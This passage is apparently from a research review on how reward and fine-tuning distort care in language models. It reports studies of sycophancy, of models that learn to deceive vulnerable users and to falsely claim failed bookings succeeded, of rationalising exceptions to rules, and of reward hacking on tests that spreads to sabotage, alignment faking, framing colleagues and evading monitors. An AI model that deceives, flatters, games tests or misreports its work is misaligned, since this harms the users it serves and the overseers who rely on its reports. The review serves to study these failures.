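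*Overlap between subjects* has the most direct support, because Seawell and colleagues varied it while keeping the fine-tuning settings the same. They suggest that general advice and compassion rely on overlapping parts of the network, while programming relies on others, but they didn't look inside the models to check. The word "overlap" also needs some care, because their general-help examples weren't about animals either. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note a related puzzle. Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest that later training shouldn't erase behaviour it doesn't contradict, and 5,000 unrelated examples don't seem to contradict compassion.

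The persona selection model suggests how later training on harmless examples might weaken care learned from text. Imagine that one possible Assistant points out harm the user didn't ask about, and another answers only the question. Most everyday questions involve no harm, so both would usually write the same reply. Suppose the observant Assistant would give a plain answer to 98 everyday questions in 100, and the literal one to all 100. Each plain answer in the training set then multiplies the odds in favour of the observant Assistant by 0.98. After 100 such examples the odds have fallen to 13% of their starting value, and after 200 to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and a real model learns far less from each example, but thousands of harmless answers could still wear away unprompted concern. Programming examples would do little damage, because both Assistants would write the same code.

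This would also explain why the effect lasted better in the larger study. ANIMA gives credit for raising a harm that nobody mentioned. Tice and colleagues ask the model to choose between two given actions, so it doesn't have to notice anything. A literal Assistant and an observant one could pick the same option, and examples of plain answers would not distinguish them. An assistant might therefore answer correctly when asked whether to check that the nursing student has someone to talk to, and still never think to check when she writes about her exam.

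If this account is right, fairly few examples in which the Assistant notices something could protect the habit. In the invented case, the literal Assistant would never write an observant reply, so a single one would outweigh all the plain answers. Seawell and colleagues propose a similar approach, adding animal-welfare scenarios to general-help data, but they haven't tested it. Researchers could vary the share of such examples from zero upward and see where the decline stops.

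Most of the later training in these studies left out care but did not train against it. The exception is Bhatia and colleagues' preference data with reversed labels, which moved models partway against their earlier positions with DPO and hardly at all with PPO. Those models had learned their positions from example answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about care from pretraining. None of these studies used RL that rewards the behaviour earlier training had taught a model to avoid.

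## How reward can distort care

Developers sometimes reward behaviour that conflicts with care, usually without meaning to. A model may learn to win people's approval instead of serving their welfare. It may keep its principles but find reasons why they don't apply. Or it may learn to cheat on one kind of task and then treat people callously elsewhere. Researchers have produced all three in experiments, and the first has also happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

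### Approval in place of welfare

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

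OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

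It is easy to see how harmless changes could add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest reply beats an agreeable one by 2 points on the primary signal and loses to it by 3 points on user feedback. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the honest reply's overall lead is

$$2(1-w) - 3w = 2 - 5w$$

The honest reply's lead is positive as long as $w$ is below 0.4. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.30 and each of two changes raises it by 0.07. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.15, but both together put it behind by 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the reweighting formula, training with one change would multiply the odds of the honest reply by about 4.5, and training with both would divide them by about 7.4. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing each change separately might miss the problem.

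OpenAI's other tests also failed to catch the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model anyway, which it now calls the wrong decision. The user trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to please people will usually do well on those measures. The trial therefore had the same weakness as the signal that had caused the problem.

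In its earlier statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The nursing student might give a thumbs-up to a reply agreeing that the examiners had robbed her and regret it a month later when she has missed the resit, but the button records only her first reaction. However, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much of the blame belongs to user feedback.

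### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had isolated this kind of signal a few months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with the assistant version of Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and let it talk to simulated users played by other language models. The simulated users gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. The conversations covered four kinds of use, with 128,000 different openings.

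In the therapy conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on the trip so that the user would stop asking. When users were undecided about something harmful, the model learned to leave out the bad consequences.

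The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost never shown it in most of the settings. Reward seems to have trouble reaching behaviour that a model hardly ever produces, such as the one-in-a-million reply in the first section, but repeated rounds can get around this. If the model first learns a slightly more indulgent reply, an even more indulgent one becomes easier to sample in the next round. A reply that starts at one in a million and becomes ten times as likely in each round reaches one in ten after five rounds.

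At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues then gave most of the therapy users better judgement. The rest had background details implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the background details did not say that the users were gullible.

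Care as a disposition includes noticing how someone is doing, and this model had become good at noticing who was vulnerable. A good counsellor who saw the same signs would be more careful with that person. Training kept the model's attention to people's circumstances but changed how it used what it noticed. The router that Marks and colleagues imagined is similar, since it changes persona to keep a user engaged.

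Such a model is hard to detect. A tester who tries it with 50 random users has about a 36% chance of never meeting one of the 2%. Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the training, even when all the users had rewarded bad behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model tried to talk the user out of the trip instead of lying.

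Williams and colleagues also asked the trained model to reason in writing before it replied, which it had not done during training. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. These passages show that a model can write about a user's well-being while encouraging self-harm, so stated concern is poor evidence of care. They don't prove that the model planned to manipulate anyone because, as the researchers note, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer.

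No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in one of their settings was unrealistic. Their argument holds even if only a small minority of users reward replies that are bad for them. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

### Whether raters prefer flattery

Most developers also train on ratings from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mathematically. It assumes a reward model with unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective. Even then, sycophancy grows if the annotators' preferences favour it.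 A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the flaw is in the preferences it predicts.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, though ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The difference was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. If a student complains that an examiner added up her marks wrongly and she is right, the better reply takes her side, and rewarding it teaches the model nothing bad. The pressure towards flattery seems to be concentrated in particular kinds of conversation, depending on whether the user's claim is right and how open she is to disagreement.

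Models may also learn some sycophancy from human text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models, but nostalgebraist did not find it in OpenAI's base models. It also describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how far a reply protects the user's self-image. Across 11 models, assistants did this 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, they endorsed whichever side the user took. Assistants that copied the average human adviser would not differ this much from people, so later training probably contributes, whether by rewarding agreement or by selecting an unusually obliging character.

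### Warmth taught by imitation

A model can also become more agreeable without reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on five assistants, including GPT-4o. They took chatbot replies from real conversations and rewrote them with more expressions of empathy, informal language and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They then tested the fine-tuned models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had made errors on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task.

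| What the question included | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing besides the question | 7.4 |
| A statement of the user's emotion | 8.9 |
| A statement that the user was sad | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. The models became least reliable with the people who most needed a careful answer. (The study's headline figure of 10 to 30 extra points is a poor guide to the typical effect, since even the largest of these averages is near the bottom of that range.)

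The damage was fairly specific, since the warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates and did about as well as before on mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks, except for one small model on one benchmark. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning itself therefore did not cause the damage, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

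People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn this association from human text, so a model that learns to sound warm may pick up these habits too. This fits the persona selection model.

In an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) also told two models to be warm in their instructions, with no further training. Errors rose by up to 14 points when users stated a wrong belief, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Instructions don't change a model's weights, so the models must already have had some link between warmth and agreement. That link could have come as easily from preference ratings as from human text, because all five models in the study had already been through ordinary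 assistant training. Repeating the warmth training on base models would help to separate the two sources.

The experiment shows that training a model's tone alone can make its replies less accurate. It doesn't show that care makes a model unreliable, because the researchers trained only a style. A caring reply to the sad user would be gentle and would still say that the Earth is round.

### Principles that stop applying

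Approval-seeking replaces the aim behind an assistant's kindness. Reward can also leave a model's stated principles in place while changing which cases it treats them as covering. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with opposing RL. They started with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They gave it *character training*, which teaches a model to follow a constitution, a written description of its values and rules. Its rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The constitution also included preferences for certain cheeses and for America, which were easy to track because the original model lacked them.

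The character training first taught the model to predict documents about the constitution. The model then learned to reproduce, without seeing the constitution, answers it had given with the constitution in view. Finally, RL rewarded it for answers that another model judged consistent with the constitution. By the end, it followed both preferences almost every time and gave fewer harmful answers.

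Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the model for breaking the rule against harm when a harmful request was worded in a particular style, and penalized it for complying with the same request in ordinary wording. They tested it on requests it had not seen in training. In the original model, which had no character training, harmful answers to requests in that style rose from 8% to 82% within 60 steps of RL. The character-trained models were at 60% after 60 steps, and by 120 steps they had reached about the same rate as the original.

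Character training therefore delayed the change somewhat. The rule against harm may have had little to do with the delay, because a model that went through the same training without that rule changed about as slowly. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on some of the other requests slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65% after 120 steps.

The two kinds of model differed more in their reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request, for instance because a weapon was small or a crime was nonviolent. The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. It often treated the request as an ordinary technical problem without mentioning a rule.

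This difference could arise without any intention to evade the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model considers its rules on half of such requests and the character-trained model on 99% of them. Suppose also that each model finds an excuse to answer one time in ten when it considers its rules, and answers three times in ten when it doesn't. Before any opposing RL, 25% of the original model's harmful answers would come with an excuse, compared with 97% of the character-trained model's. Rewarding harmful answers strengthens the reasoning that led to them, and if character training has made a model consult its rules almost every time, nearly all of that reasoning argues for an exception.

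If something like this happens with care, an assistant could still sound sincerely concerned for vulnerable people while counting fewer and fewer people as vulnerable. If a phone company rewards its assistant for selling a more expensive contract, for example, the assistant might consider each time whether a widower is in a fit state to decide, and always conclude that he is. It would still give good answers to questions about its values, so the change would show only in its decisions about particular customers.

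Khursheed and colleagues tried to restore the refusals by putting the constitution in the model's instructions and by starting its reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. This makes sense if the model had retained the rule but learned to reason that its harmful answers didn't break it, because a reminder of the rule wouldn't correct that reasoning.

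Explaining the constitution's rules also made little difference. One version gave no reasons, another said that the model had to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from the pro-America preference. All three led to similar rates of harmful answers and similar excuses. Other researchers have found that explanations help a model extend its values to new situations, but the explanation based on national interest was odd. The study didn't include a rule against harm justified by the welfare of the people harmed, which might have held up better.

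The same study included RL on programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating. On one test, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of the training didn't reduce the cheating. On one of the two programming tests, models that monitored the work for cheating caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats. A monitor can look for arguments against a rule, but this result suggests that a well-behaved character can sometimes make misconduct harder to see. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that opposing RL may have been one factor in incidents like that of July 2026, when OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)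 examines that incident.

### What the opposing reward left alone

The damage was mostly to behavior similar to what the reward encouraged. After the RL that rewarded harmful answers, the original model lied more often on a test of honesty, while the character-trained models lied barely more than before. After the RL that rewarded cheating on programming, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with easily exploited scoring rules. The preference for certain cheeses mostly remained after both kinds of RL.

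Some traits outside the rewarded behaviour also weakened. The preference for America often faded, even when the later RL did not oppose the constitution. On a test of harmful actions by AI agents, every model got somewhat worse after training on harmful answers, and slightly worse after training on cheating. Overall, the character-trained models lost nearly all of their trained character where the reward conflicted with it, and some of it elsewhere.

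This helps explain why some earlier studies were more reassuring. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models further on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model gave worse advice but mostly kept its general conduct. Here too, good conduct elsewhere survived to some extent, but the conduct that the reward opposed did not. For someone who relies on an assistant, it therefore matters whether the reward ever opposes care in the kind of conversation she is having.

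Khursheed and colleagues describe their method as very contrived. In the first kind of RL, half the requests in each step included the special wording, and in the second, every programming task allowed cheating. They used one model of modest size and trained it once on each constitution. Because the setup was contrived, the result is a poor estimate of how often this happens in ordinary development, but it was a clear test of character training.

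### When cheating spreads

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that reward hacking could change how a model behaves towards people, even though a program that fools its tests hurts nobody directly. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat in programming environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their trainers' aims. In earlier experiments, similar malice spread from training on examples of insecure code, but here the models learned from reward.

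Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct solution would fail, then told the model about ways to cheat and rewarded it for passing. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end. Its misalignment scores rose as the cheating began, with no such rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

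The score combined ten measures. Some came from long conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour. In one staged scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can invent a violation and frame a colleague. Framing an innocent colleague to gain a larger role clearly shows indifference to that person. These scenarios are very different from a conversation with a worried student, though, and a model's results on them may not match how kindly it would treat her.

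Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the spread, consistent with the inoculation results described earlier. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could do the same in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more leniently.

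After learning to cheat, the models with the documents scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than those without them (0.25 to 0.36). The documents had already raised the score somewhat on one blackmail scenario before any RL, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

A second set of documents worked as intended. They described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. After learning to cheat, the model cited consequences much more often when explaining its moral judgements. So documents could add a new association but couldn't remove an old one. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining links cheating to bad character, and that their documents were too few to break this link and may even have strengthened it.

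In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding good documents to a model's training text had an effect that largely lasted through ordinary assistant training, which did not reward the opposite behaviour. Jose and Stastny's results were less hopeful. Their model professed the belief it had read, but once reward pushed against that belief, it behaved as if it believed something else. A developer who wants an assistant to stay considerate while it learns to compete for scores may not be able to rely on what the assistant says about consideration before that training.

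### When cheating stays contained

Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. Another group of researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on varied programming tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat and tried it on new tasks, but their scores on the misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used stayed close to zero or no worse than before training. Even when the researchers told a model during training that cheating was evil and forbidden, it kept cheating without becoming malicious in other ways.

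Other results lie between these extremes. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute got their models to cheat reliably, but wider misalignment appeared in only some runs and tests. In Khursheed and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-20b and its character-trained versions also cheated, but without any egregious change of character.

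The choice of model may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b do become broadly malicious after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. How a model learns about cheating could matter too. Jose and Stastny used the instructions to tell their model about the tricks, whereas Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b found them by trial and error. A model that finds a trick by accident may learn only the trick, while one that has encountered "reward hacking" as a named kind of misconduct may connect its own cheating to that concept and to everything else human text says about people who cheat.

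The persona selection model is consistent with both outcomes, depending on which characters the language model treats as likely to cheat. In the insecure-code example, a malicious programmer became more probable than a careless one because a careless one would have left fewer holes. But a harmless corner-cutter might cheat just as often as an unscrupulous character, and then the cheating would not change the odds between them, however long training lasted. If the corner-cutter started out more probable, he would stay so, and the language model would learn to cheat but otherwise behave decently. Newer pretraining text may contain many accounts of coding assistants that cheat on tests and mean no harm, which would make the corner-cutter more probable from the start.

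The variety of tricks might also help explain why the studies' results differ. A model that learns one trick and uses it on every task might take on the role of a cheat, while a model that needs a different trick for each task might learn a set of techniques but no general attitude. The researchers who proposed this say they thought of it after seeing their results, and they can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have produced a more consistent drive to cheat. The studies also differ in their models, tasks, hints and amount of training, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time in a single model.
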